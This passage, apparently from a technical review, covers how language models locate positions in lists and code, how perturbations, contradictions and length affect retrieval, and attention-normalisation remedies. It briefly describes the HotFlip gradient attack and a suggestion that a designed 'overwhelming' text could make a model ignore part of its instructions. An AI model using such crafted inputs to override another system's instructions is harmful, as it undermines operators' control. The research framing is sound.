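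Zhang and Xiong did not test their conjecture by changing a model's internal vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did change such vectors, in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but their questions named an item instead of giving its number. In the middle of long lists, where the positional signal was vague, the models relied more on two other signals, one that matched the name in the question and one that pointed directly to the answer. A question such as "What is the seventh item?" contains no name to match, which may be one reason it is harder.

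### Letting the model write out the steps

In the reasoning test, Zhang and Xiong let Qwen models write up to 256 tokens before answering. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average accuracy across forward and backward questions about letters rose from 63% to 94%. Almost all of the improvement was on backward questions, which the model still often got wrong.

Reasoning made little difference to the 2B and 4B models and sometimes made them slightly worse. The token limit may have contributed. It leaves room to number 20 letters once, but reasoning models often write much more than that before they answer.

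Numbering the list lets the model find an item by its content instead of its position. Once the model has written "19: M", it can find the letter by matching "19".

Reasoning helps less if the model doesn't write down the positions. *LongReasonArena* (2025) gave QwQ, a reasoning model, a list of numbers and asked for the positions of two that add up to a given total. QwQ sometimes found the right pair but gave the wrong positions. At other times, it calculated the number it needed but missed that number earlier in the list.

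### Training on positions

Zhang and Xiong also built PosBench, a training set of about 70,000 questions on positions in lists, code and ordinary text. Among the generated questions, 70% count backward and 70% start from another item. They fine-tuned models on it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy on 20-letter lists improved in all four model families they tried.

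They wrote PyIndex to test whether the skill carried over to code. The model has to work out the value of a short Python expression. In Python, xs[2] is the third item of the list xs, because counting starts at 0, and xs[-2] is the second from the end. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B.

| Type of expression | Example | Before training | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | xs[2] | 93% | 99% |
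| Backward | xs[-2] | 17% | 71% |
| Index to be calculated | xs[1+2] | 22% | 68% |
| Several operations | sorted(xs)[2] | 23% | 72% |
| Index taken from the list | xs[xs[1]] | 6% | 44% |
| Average | | 32.2% | 70.8% |

The paper reports 20 questions per type, but some of its percentages are not multiples of 5, as they would have to be with 20 questions. The published figures would fit 100 questions per type. With either number, most of the gains are too large to be due to chance.

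The scores before training also suggest that combining steps is part of the problem. The model could almost always evaluate xs[2], but usually failed when it had to calculate the index first. This comparison is imperfect because some of the calculated indices also count from the end of the list.

Full fine-tuning, which changes all of the model's weights, raised the PyIndex average only to 36.2%. That run used a fifth as much training data as the LoRA run and a lower learning rate, so the comparison does not show that LoRA is the better method.

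After training, Qwen3.5-4B still got more than half of the nested expressions wrong, and the average for the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose only from 43.8% to 52.6%. These scores are for answers without reasoning or tools. A model that can run Python would get the correct value by executing the expression.

### Finding the nth earlier request

The best-known long-context test that involves position is MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes OpenAI's open version. The model reads a long artificial conversation with several identical requests, such as "write a riddle about cars", each with a different reply. It then has to write a given string of random characters, followed by a copy of one of the replies, such as the sixth riddle about cars. The score measures how closely the text matches the right reply, and is zero if the random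 string is missing.

In MRCR, the model therefore has to find the riddles about cars by their content and then pick the sixth by its position among them. It also has to copy the reply accurately, so a low score doesn't show which step failed.

In September 2025, Mai and Attia tested models from five companies on conversations of up to about 128,000 words. The best score was 0.256, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.214. OpenAI's version has two, four or eight identical requests per conversation. If the sample contained equal numbers of each, a model that copied one of the matching replies at random would average at least 0.29. So some of the errors may have come from leaving out the random string or copying the wrong kind of text, rather than from choosing the wrong matching reply.

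Scores on a later version, MRCR v2, have risen sharply, though not with every release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported scores of 100% with eight identical requests in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% in 512,000 to 1 million tokens. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% in the same ranges. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* reported that the score for Anthropic's models at 256,000 tokens fell from 91.9% to 59.2% with Claude Opus 4.7.

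GPT-6 Astra's result shows that at least one model can pick out the nth matching request in a very long text. It does not show whether the model can count from the end without reasoning. MRCR's sample questions require counting from the start, and the announcement includes no results for counting from the end. OpenAI also reports the best score from any reasoning setting, so the score may come from a run that used reasoning.

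A model can do well on MRCR and still make mistakes on short lists. Claude Opus 4.6 often missed the second-to-last of four letters, but it scored 76% on MRCR v2 with a million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*.

### Editing code by line number

Position errors matter most when a program acts on the model's answer. If a coding agent (a language model that edits files by itself) gives line 40 as the line to replace when the correct line is 41, the editing tool may replace line 40 without warning.

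Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write edits in several formats. Some gave line numbers, and others quoted enough of the existing code to identify the place. The table shows the share of tasks the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five task sets.

| How the model specifies an edit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Line numbers | 14.1% |
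| Line numbers, with every input line numbered | 31.1% |
| Line numbers and three lines of context | 33.2% |
| The same, with every input line numbered | 37.7% |
| The shortest quotation that identifies the place | 45.7% |
| A quotation with at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
| No location, because the model rewrites all the code | 57.1% |

Numbering the input lines helped a lot, but every format based on quotations did better than every format based on line numbers. The line-number formats also require the model to state how many lines each change covers, so the comparison tests more than lookup.

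*Explainable Fault Localization for Programming Assignments via LLM-Guided Annotation* (2025) describes the same weakness when models locate bugs. In preliminary tests, models often gave the wrong line number even when every line began with its number. The researchers instead asked the model to copy out the program and add a marker at the end of each faulty line. Ordinary software then matched the marked lines to the original.

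A line number that is correct when an edit is prepared can be wrong by the time the edit is applied. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and then changed the files slightly before applying them. No language model was involved, so the test isolates the effect of an outdated location. After a shift of one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that used a function's name to locate it replaced the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files contained two functions with the same name.

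Inserting a line at the top of a file changes the number of every line below it but not their text. Similarly, adding "Eve chose pink" to the front of the earlier sentence changed the second colour but not Bob's. Quoting a line therefore still identifies it after the insertion, as long as the quoted text occurs only once.

Quotations also have a weakness, because the model has to reproduce the text exactly. According to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), most of an agent's errors in practice come from editing tools that require an exact match, since the model's quotation often differs slightly in spacing or indentation. The paper recommends trying an exact match first and then progressively looser ones.

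But looser matching can bring back the silent errors. In Althoubi's tests, edits located by exact quotation never changed the wrong place, but only 17.6% of them worked after the files had changed, partly because some changes altered the indentation. Approximate matching raised the success rate to 97.7%, with 2.3% of edits going to the wrong place. For edits with several separate parts, each with a shorter quotation, the error rate rose to 39%. Althoubi's tool accepts approximate matches but rejects quotations that are too short or match more than one place, and it made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

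The best format may also depend on the model. Aider, one of eleven coding agents examined in *Harness Engineering* (2026), has 13 edit formats, each with its own instructions, and chooses one based on the model in use.

People who point a model to a place in a file face the same choice. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports that on large files, weaker models made far more correct edits when a reviewer's comment gave an accurate location and quoted the code. But when the location was wrong, the models followed it anyway.

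### When a label or a tool can do the counting

A model can answer many questions about position without counting. To read the five latest entries in a log, for example, an agent can run a command that prints the last five lines of the file. The model only has to write the number 5 in the command, which counts the lines. If entries can arrive out of order, sorting them by timestamp first is safer.

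Software can number each message in a conversation as it arrives, so that the model can find an earlier request by matching the text "request 6". These numbers don't identify "the sixth riddle about cars" if other requests come in between, because they count every message. A program can instead select the riddles about cars and return the sixth.

OpenAI describes an experimental feature of its coding tool, Codex, that lets GPT-6 Astra search the earlier parts of a long session for a requirement or a test result. The agent can then look for a message by its content, without remembering how many messages ago it appeared.

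Tools don't help if the model still has to supply a position it worked out by counting. An agent that needs to change a particular line should search for the line's text and use the location the search returns. If another process could change the file in the meantime, the tool should check the text again immediately before editing.

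## Shuffled, replaced and competing text in full language models

Most reading does not require exact positions, though some tasks, such as giving the right line number, do. Language models, like people, can follow a paragraph with a few words out of order. But a single contradictory sentence can make such a model fail to retrieve a fact that it otherwise retrieves easily.

### Moving words and changing position numbers

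Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, disturbed word order by shuffling some of the input words, shuffling the keys inside each attention layer, or adding random offsets to the keys' position numbers. The table shows how accurately Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct then answered questions about research papers, with every shift limited to five places.

| Share disturbed | Words shuffled | Keys shuffled | Position numbers offset |
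|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 42.4% | 42.3% | 42.7% |
| 5% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.4% |
| 10% | 41.4% | 41.2% | 42.4% |
| 50% | 37.4% | 35.1% | 37.2% |

Disturbing 5% of the tokens made almost no difference, and even disturbing half of them lowered the score by only five to seven points. The model can find most answers to such questions by content, so the test is weak evidence about tasks that need an exact position.

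Han and Ji also measured perplexity on scientific papers. Shuffling 1% of the tokens over distances of up to 1,000 tokens raised it by only 0.02, from 3.688, which is an average increase of 0.005 nats per token. (A nat is a unit of loss; each extra nat divides a token's probability by about 2.7.) If the whole increase came from the shuffled tokens, it would be about half a nat for each of them. A word hundreds of places from where it belongs should usually add more loss than that by itself, so the figure may mostly reflect the words that were not moved.

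### Do position and meaning add separately?

Han and Ji explain this tolerance by the way position and meaning combine in the attention score. For a fixed query, they calculated the score that each key would get at each distance, which gives a grid like the one used to define positional and symbolic heads. They then approximated every entry as a sum:

score ≈ (a term for the distance) + (a term for the token)

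In the Llama model they studied, the approximation had a correlation of 0.947 with the actual scores.

RoPE doesn't guarantee this, because it rotates the whole key and so mixes content with distance. Han and Ji found that a few slowly rotating pairs dominate the scores, and that the keys in these pairs are nearly the same for every token, with a large shared part and a small part specific to the token. Rotating the shared part gives a term that depends only on distance. The token's own part rotates too, but so slowly that its contribution hardly changes with distance. A formula based on this pattern had a correlation of 0.959 with the scores.

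However, a head can score tokens by adding separate token and distance terms and still not tolerate shuffling. For example, a head that gives the previous token a score of 10 and every other token 0 fits this sum exactly, with a token term of zero, but swapping the previous token with another completely changes what the head reads. To tolerate shuffling, a head also needs a distance term that changes gradually, so that moving a word five places barely affects its score.

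The approximation can also produce large errors in individual weights. A correlation of 0.947 leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3, the typical error is about 1, enough to change a token's weight relative to another's by a factor of 2.6.

### Replaced tokens and the heads that respond

Replacing words raises a language model's loss more than moving them a few places. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and measured the average loss of four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models. The smallest GPT-2 had a loss of 3.92 nats on the original text.

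| Change to the text | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms for some words | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| One stretch of tokens shuffled | 4.37 | 6.02 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because changing 5% of the characters alters far more than 5% of the words. The loss formula also includes predictions of the altered text. A token drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary has an average loss of at least 10.8 nats, however good the model is. So at 5%, these tokens account for at least two fifths of the increase, and only the rest can come from worse predictions of other tokens.

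To see which heads responded, Chan and colleagues scored all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 on several functions, such as induction, in which a head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. They then measured how much each head's attention spread out when 30% of the tokens were random or shuffled.

| Head function | Spread of attention, random tokens | Spread of attention, shuffled | Loss recovered, random tokens | Loss recovered, shuffled |
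|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the previous token | −0.47 | −0.67 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Induction | 0.57 | 0.61 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Copies the tokens it attends to | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The numbers are rank correlations across heads. Stronger induction heads tended to spread their attention more, which makes sense because both changes break up the repeated sequences that these heads follow. Stronger previous-token heads tended to spread theirs less, as expected of heads that attend by position.

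The last two columns come from activation patching. Chan and colleagues ran the model on the altered text but replaced one head's output with its output on the original text, then measured how much of the added loss disappeared. Patching removed the most loss in heads that copy tokens, not in those whose attention had spread most.

Patching intervenes on a head's output, so it can show that the output affects the loss, but the correlation with copying does not establish that copying is the reason. Nobody changed a head's ability to copy without changing the rest of the head, and heads that copy well might have more influence on the output. Chan and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing heads in the same layer and adjusting for the size of their value and output matrices. The correlations remained, at 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling.

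Tests with random changes also underestimate how much a chosen change can affect the model. The researchers used the HotFlip attack, which uses the model's gradients to find the replacements that raise the loss most. With up to 5% of the tokens replaced, the smallest GPT-2's loss rose to 5.38, compared with 4.81 for random tokens at the same positions. Part of that gap may arise only because the chosen tokens are harder to predict. But the text the model then generated also changed more than it did with random tokens, and both results held for all six models.

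### Added length and added rivals

Liu's experiments showed that rival sentences draw attention away from a hidden fact, and also tested whether length alone does harm. The trials changed only the surrounding text, keeping the prompt's length and the hidden sentence's position fixed. The table shows the median loss on the correct code for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, relative to a prompt with no filler.

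| Surrounding text | Added loss (nats) | Correct answer's probability divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| Random numbers, hidden from attention | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Sentences giving codes for various things | 4.76 | 117 |

Visible neutral filler was nearly harmless here, as it was in three of the other four models at up to 4,000 tokens. The exception, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens.

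The middle row bears on a disagreement about whether length alone reduces accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) concluded that it does, because accuracy still fell when they hid the filler from attention and left the other tokens' position numbers unchanged. Liu reproduced that drop on multiple-choice questions but found that, in retrieval, hiding the filler reduced accuracy much more than leaving it visible. This is probably because hiding the filler leaves a long gap between the visible tokens' position numbers, and such gaps did not occur in training. Models that can handle small position offsets can therefore still fail when a gap is thousands of tokens long.

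Competing sentences reduced accuracy mainly when they gave a different code for the same thing. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models' accuracy was 97% to 100% without such a contradiction and 25% to 52% with at least one.

But a contradiction also makes the question ambiguous. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7305, nothing in the prompt shows which is correct. A reader who assigned equal probability to k + 1 conflicting codes would have a loss of ln(k + 1) nats.

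| Contradicting sentences | Loss of an even split | Qwen2.5-1.5B's mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.26 |

A reader with no reason to prefer one code therefore cannot avoid about half of the loss. The 32,000-token prompts contained about 50 contradictions on average, and splitting probability evenly among the codes would account for 3.9 of the observed 4.76 nats. The experiment is strong evidence that contradictions matter more than length, but weaker evidence that irrelevant text confuses the model.

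Liu also found that, across 126,473 trials, attention to the hidden sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. In trials without a contradiction, where losses were small, attention explained only 2% to 10%, so it mainly predicts the loss caused by contradictions.

### Proving that added text cannot change the output

Experiments can test only some of the texts that someone might add to a prompt. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) gives a way to prove that, when a prompt contains a particular fixed text and always ends with the same token, no added text up to a given length changes the model's most likely next token. The paper's term for this is that the fixed text "overwhelms" the model.

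The proof compares the worst-case deviation with the gap between the two highest output scores for one example of added text. The worst-case deviation is the furthest that any possible next token's output score can move when the added text changes. If the deviation is less than half the gap, the most likely next token can't change.

Suppose the two highest output scores are 8 and 5, so half the gap is 1.5. If no score can move by more than 1.4, the higher score stays at or above 6.6 and the lower one at or below 6.4. If the limit is 1.6, the higher score could fall to 6.4 while the lower one rises to 6.6, so the test is inconclusive, though real text might not ever reverse them.

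Nobody can compute the exact deviation by trying every text, so Stambler and colleagues calculate an upper limit in three steps:

1. They find the highest attention score that an added token could get at each position.
2. From these scores, they work out the largest share of attention that the added text could take from the fixed text.
3. They calculate how far this share could move the head's output, and then how far the later steps could enlarge that movement.

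For example, if 480 fixed tokens score at least 0 and 20 added tokens score at most 2, the added text can receive at most 24% of the attention. With 4,980 fixed tokens, it can receive at most 3%. This is the same 1/n effect, but unlike the continuity theorem, the calculation gives a usable number for a particular model and prompt.

Stambler and colleagues tested the method on a small one-layer model without a causal mask. The fixed text had up to 500 tokens, and the added text could be any reordering of a quotation from *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea*. They obtained certificates for some combinations, such as a fixed text of "what is it" repeated many times, followed by the words from *Hamlet* in any order. Each certificate covers far too many orderings to test one by one.

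The experiments covered only reorderings because the paper's limits are much tighter in that case. The model normalises each vector entry across the whole sequence, so a new token can change the vectors of all the fixed tokens, but reordering the same tokens cannot. The usual layer normalisation works on each token separately, so it would avoid this problem in the first layer. For models with several layers, the paper's limits are too loose to be useful.

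The printed formula also mistakenly omits the head's value matrix from its term for the fixed text, although the proof includes it. The certificates are valid only if the program that computed them included the matrix.

A certificate proves that the answer stays the same, but the answer may still be wrong. Users want the same answer when the added text is irrelevant, but if that text contains a bug that the model should report, the certificate proves that the model will miss it. Stambler and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could use an overwhelming text to make a model ignore part of its instructions.

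### Small averages and single failures

The same model can show both Han and Ji's small changes in perplexity and Liu's large losses, because a single error in a long text barely changes perplexity, as the bit-copying test showed. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the increase of 0.02 that Han and Ji measured could come from about 12 tokens whose probability fell from 0.99 to 0.01.

Most tokens are also easy to predict from the words just before them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA2, which can read only 4,096 tokens at once, had about the same perplexity as models built for much longer texts. Among the long-context models, perplexity did not correlate with performance on most tasks, including question answering.

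Perplexity can even favour the less accurate of two models. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions with the same confidence every time. If its accuracy is a and it gives its chosen answer a probability of c, the average loss is

−a·ln(c) − (1 − a)·ln(1 − c)

A model with 95% accuracy and a confidence of 0.999 has a higher loss (0.35) than one with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.9 (0.33), because it is so confident in the few cases where it is wrong.

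They saw something similar in a small transformer trained on parity, comparing versions saved every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, as in training, lower loss was strongly correlated with higher accuracy (−0.94 between loss and accuracy). On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest losses.

One remedy is to measure only the tokens that matter. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares two nearly identical prompts and checks whether the difference in perplexity comes from the few "pivotal" tokens that should cause it. This works when the experimenter knows in advance which tokens those are.

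### Choosing a measurement

The right test depends on what someone wants to claim about the model.

| Claim | Suitable measurement |
|---|---|
| The model still predicts ordinary text well after some words move | Average loss on the words that did not move |
| It can still find a particular fact in a longer text | Probability of the correct answer, with neutral filler of the same length as a comparison |
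| It notices a change that matters | Accuracy on pairs of prompts with different correct answers |
| It resists deliberately chosen changes | An attack such as HotFlip, which can find failures but not rule them out |
| No added text of a given kind can change the next token | A certificate |
| A particular head contributes to the result | Patching or switching off that head |

Most of these measurements cover one token or a short answer, and a longer response can still change. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny random changes to the embeddings of a prompt and generated responses with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, always taking the most likely next token. In about 90% of the pairs they compared, the two responses started out identical, then differed at one token and quickly diverged. When they limited attention to a medium-sized window of recent tokens,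 the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any token, and the responses stayed the same.

Two differently worded responses can still reach the same conclusion, so an experimenter has to check the final answers in a model's completed responses before claiming that its long answers are reliable.

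## Changing the normalisation to keep attention sharp

Researchers have tried to counter dispersion by changing the scores, the function that turns them into weights, the size of the head's output, and the rule that the weights must sum to one.

| Remedy | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-length scaling | Multiplies all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length | One learned number per head |
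| Sparse attention, such as entmax | Gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero | Needs its own fast code |
| Output normalisation | Rescales the head's output to a standard size | Enlarges noise along with the signal |
| Weights that need not sum to one | Lets a head output nothing | The output's size can depend on the length |

### Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the length

Suppose a target's score is higher than all the others by g, the other n − 1 tokens tie, and the model multiplies every score by s·ln n, where s is a constant. The margin becomes s·g·ln n, and the exponential of that is n^(sg), so the target's weight is

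w = n^(sg) / (n^(sg) + n − 1)

If sg is greater than 1, the target's term outgrows the n − 1 others and its weight approaches 1. If sg is less than 1, its weight approaches 0.

| sg | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Chiang and Cholak used this scaling in a hand-built transformer that reports whether the first bit of a string is 1. Their model is exactly at the threshold, and the first bit gets n/(2n − 1) of the weight, slightly more than all the others combined. They also trained translation models on sentences of up to 20 tokens. Scaling significantly improved the translation of longer sentences but made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

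In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) made s a learned number for each head. He proved that the top token's weight approaches 1 if its lead over the second-highest score is more than 1/s, and approaches 0 if its lead over the lowest score is less than 1/s. When all the other tokens tie, the two leads are the same, and the theorem reduces to the threshold sg = 1. Otherwise the result can also depend on how many tokens score close to the top one. For example, if only about √n tokens tie for second place and the rest score far lower, the top token's weight approaches 1 when sg exceeds 1/2.

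In one of Nakanishi's examples, the target token scores 3, every other token scores −2, and s is 0.43. With 10,000 tokens, the scaling multiplies this margin of 5 by 0.43 × ln 10,000, or about 4, and raises the target's attention weight from 0.015 to above 0.9999.

### Length tests of log-length scaling

The choice of a logarithm also has some experimental support. Nakanishi let a 162-million-parameter model learn a separate multiplier for every length from 1 to 1,024 tokens, and the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve.

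Nakanishi then trained models of this size with and without the scaling, which added 144 parameters, and tested whether they could find a seven-digit number hidden in longer texts. The model with scaling found the number reliably at about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed on all but short texts. In texts of 8,000 tokens, even the standard model's best heads gave the number almost no attention.

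The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of scaling. Before testing, Nakanishi slowed RoPE's rotations by raising its base from 10,000 to 500,000, without further training. This made the standard model worse even on short texts, so part of the gap may reflect how well each model worked with the new rotations. However, *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) also reports that the scaling improved retrieval at longer lengths with almost all the positional encodings it tested.

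Adding the scaling after training works less well. Nakanishi set s to 0.168 in an already trained model so that the multiplier averaged 1 over the training lengths. The multiplier was only 0.39 at the tenth token, which flattened attention early in the text and may explain why the loss rose there. The model found hidden numbers better than the standard model did, but much less well than a model trained with scaling from the start.

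Adding a learned constant to the multiplier, making it s·ln n + b, slightly lowered the training loss but hurt retrieval in long texts. This may be because b can make attention sharp enough at the training lengths without a large s.

### How fast the multiplier should grow

More scaling is not always better. In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues study a simplified layer in which every token has a similarity of 1 to itself and ρ to every other token. With a multiplier of γ·ln n, the threshold is γ = 1/(1 − ρ). This is the same threshold as sg = 1, since each token's lead in its own attention is 1 − ρ.

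If ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 2. Below it, all the tokens' vectors point in the same direction after one layer, unless the model adds the layer's input back in. Above it, each token attends only to itself, so the layer moves no information between tokens. Exactly at the threshold, the similarity between two tokens rises from 0.5 to 0.8. When the similarities vary, a range of multipliers can also make each token attend to a small group of others.

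The multiplier should grow logarithmically here because the best key's lead stays the same as the sequence grows. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, instead draw the keys at random from a sphere in d dimensions. As the number of keys grows, the nearest ones get closer to the query and the best key's lead shrinks. The multiplier must then grow like n^(2/(d − 1)) to keep a few of the nearest keys distinguishable from the rest.

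With d = 3, that means growth in proportion to n, much faster than a logarithm. With d = 65, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens requires an increase of only 24%, while the logarithm doubles. Keys that lie on a lower-dimensional surface behave as if d were smaller, so the required rate depends on how a head's keys are arranged.

Heads also differ in how sharp they should be. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, measured how many tokens a head effectively attends to by dividing 1 by the sum of its squared attention weights. In Llama-3-8B, this number stayed between 1 and 2 at all text lengths for one head in layer 29, but grew roughly in proportion to text length for a head in the first layer. Sharpening the first-layer head would make it harder for that head to gather information from the whole text.

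They therefore let each head learn how fast its multiplier grows, by making the multiplier depend on a logarithmic term raised to a learned power. After the first layer, the average power was about 0.1 in their pretrained models. At 16 times the reference length, a power of 0.1 raises the multiplier by only 15%, while a power of 1 quadruples it. Nakanishi's s also differs between heads, but every multiplier still grows in proportion to the logarithm.

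### Giving some tokens no weight at all

Entmax replaces the exponential with a function that has a cut-off. Its weights are

weight of token j = max(0, (α − 1)sⱼ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where the function chooses τ so that the weights sum to one, and α controls how sparse they are. As α approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax. The five scores in the table come from an example in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*.

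| Score | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Entmax, α = 2 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 2, τ is 1.47, so any token scoring below 1.47 gets zero weight. Adding a thousand tokens with a score of 1.4 leaves the bottom row unchanged, but under softmax it cuts the top weight from 0.29 to 0.002.

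With entmax, a target takes all the weight at any sequence length once its score leads the others by 1/(α − 1), which is 2 when α is 1.5. Softmax needs a lead of 11.4 to give a target 0.9 of the weight against 10,000 tied tokens. But entmax can't separate tokens whose scores are nearly equal. If 10,000 tokens tie for first, each gets 1/10,000 of the weight, and the paper's guarantee against dispersion applies only if the number of tokens with nonzero weight grows more slowly than the sequence.

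A fixed α can also make attention too selective, because random scores cover a wider range as their number grows. The paper's adaptive version, ASEntmax, multiplies the scores by δ + β(ln n)^γ before applying entmax. The model computes β and γ from the current token, and γ can be negative, which slows or reverses the sharpening.

The table shows the paper's accuracy figures. The researchers trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens for the first two tasks, and language models with 420 million parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens for the third.

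| Task | Test length | Softmax | Log-length scaling | Entmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall the value stored with a key | 16,384 | 80.2% | 90.6% | 66.8% | 99.0% |
| The same | 65,536 | 3.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% | 95.3% |
| Reverse a sequence | 128 | 0% | 0% | 86.0% | 99.8% |
| The same | 256 | 0% | 0% | 28.5% | 96.4% |
| Find a hidden passkey | 16,000 | 0.8% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 97.4% |

Log-length scaling helped a lot with finding tokens by content but did not help with reversal, which depends on position. It scored highest on copying a sequence, another positional task, with 95.8% at 4,096 tokens, compared with 86.6% for ASEntmax and 85.5% for softmax. The published copying results for plain entmax repeat its reversal results, apparently by mistake. No method could sort sequences of 512 tokens.

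Plain entmax rarely found the passkey at 16,000 tokens, yet its perplexity on scientific papers of that length was much better than log-length scaling's (10.07 against 12.31). Average prediction error was again a poor indicator of whether a model could find one particular fact.

In these experiments, half of each model's heads had no positional encoding and the other half used ALiBi, so the results may not carry over to models with RoPE. Sparse attention is also harder to run efficiently. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a model for tabular data, points out that alternatives to softmax need special code and don't work with FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation. Fast code for entmax exists, but log-length scaling can use the standard code because it only multiplies the query by a number.

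### Restoring the size of the output

A dispersed head also produces smaller outputs, because averaging many unrelated values tends to cancel them. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, fed random tokens to Llama-3.2-1B without positional encoding. The variation in a first-layer attention output across sequences fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sequence length. The rest of the network therefore receives much smaller attention outputs on long texts than it did in training.

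The proposed remedy is to apply layer normalisation directly to the attention output. One-head models were trained on lists of up to 16 items, with 100 training runs for each design, and tested on longer lists.

| Task | Items | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest item | 1,024 | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| The same | 4,096 | 44.2% | 49.2% |
| The same | 16,384 | 20.8% | 22.6% |
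| Look up an item by its key | 1,024 | 67.6% | 71.7% |
| The same | 16,384 | 17.8% | 22.4% |

The gains are consistent but small. Normalisation multiplies everything in the output by the same number. If the target contributes 0.01 and the other tokens contribute noise of 0.1, enlarging the output a hundredfold gives 1 and 10, so the target is still ten times smaller than the noise. Rescaling also cannot separate two inputs that have already produced the same average. For example, the values 1 and 3 average to 2, and so do 2 and 2.

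Normalisation works better when the average still contains the answer and has only shrunk in size. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies such a task. A model reads a list without repeats and has to give equal probability to every token missing from it. A head can solve this by attending equally to all the tokens in the list and using each one to lower that token's probability. With s tokens in the list, each contribution shrinks to 1/s of its size.

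Normalising the output reverses part of this shrinkage. If the s contributions are perpendicular and equally long, their average has a length proportional to 1/√s. Dividing by that length makes each contribution's size proportional to 1/√s instead of 1/s. With 100 tokens, each contribution keeps a tenth of its size rather than a hundredth.

In tests with a vocabulary of nine tokens, models that normalised after attention were trained on lists of three and could handle longer ones. Zsámboki and colleagues also found that length generalisation improved for finding the largest item and matching nested brackets, but the benefit was less consistent on two simple formal languages. The method takes little computation, but earlier work cited in the paper shows that normalising after each step, as the original transformer did, can make early training unstable.

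### Why some heads need an attention sink

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to retrieve. Many heads then put most of that weight on an attention sink, often the first token. Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a softmax model can't solve some tasks without a sink.

In Ran-Milo's task, each sequence contains one trigger token. The model has to output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token, when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else. A head in Gemma 7B behaves similarly, responding to apostrophes and otherwise attending to the first token.

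For a one-layer model with small enough error, the theorem states that nearly all the weight at every other position must be on the start token, with probability as close to one as desired. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that at a position without the trigger, an ordinary token gets a substantial weight. The output there must be close to zero, so that token's value must be close to zero too. The proof rules out the possibility that several values cancel by considering shorter sequences.
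2. At the trigger, the same token must contribute its content to the average. A value close to zero can't carry that content.
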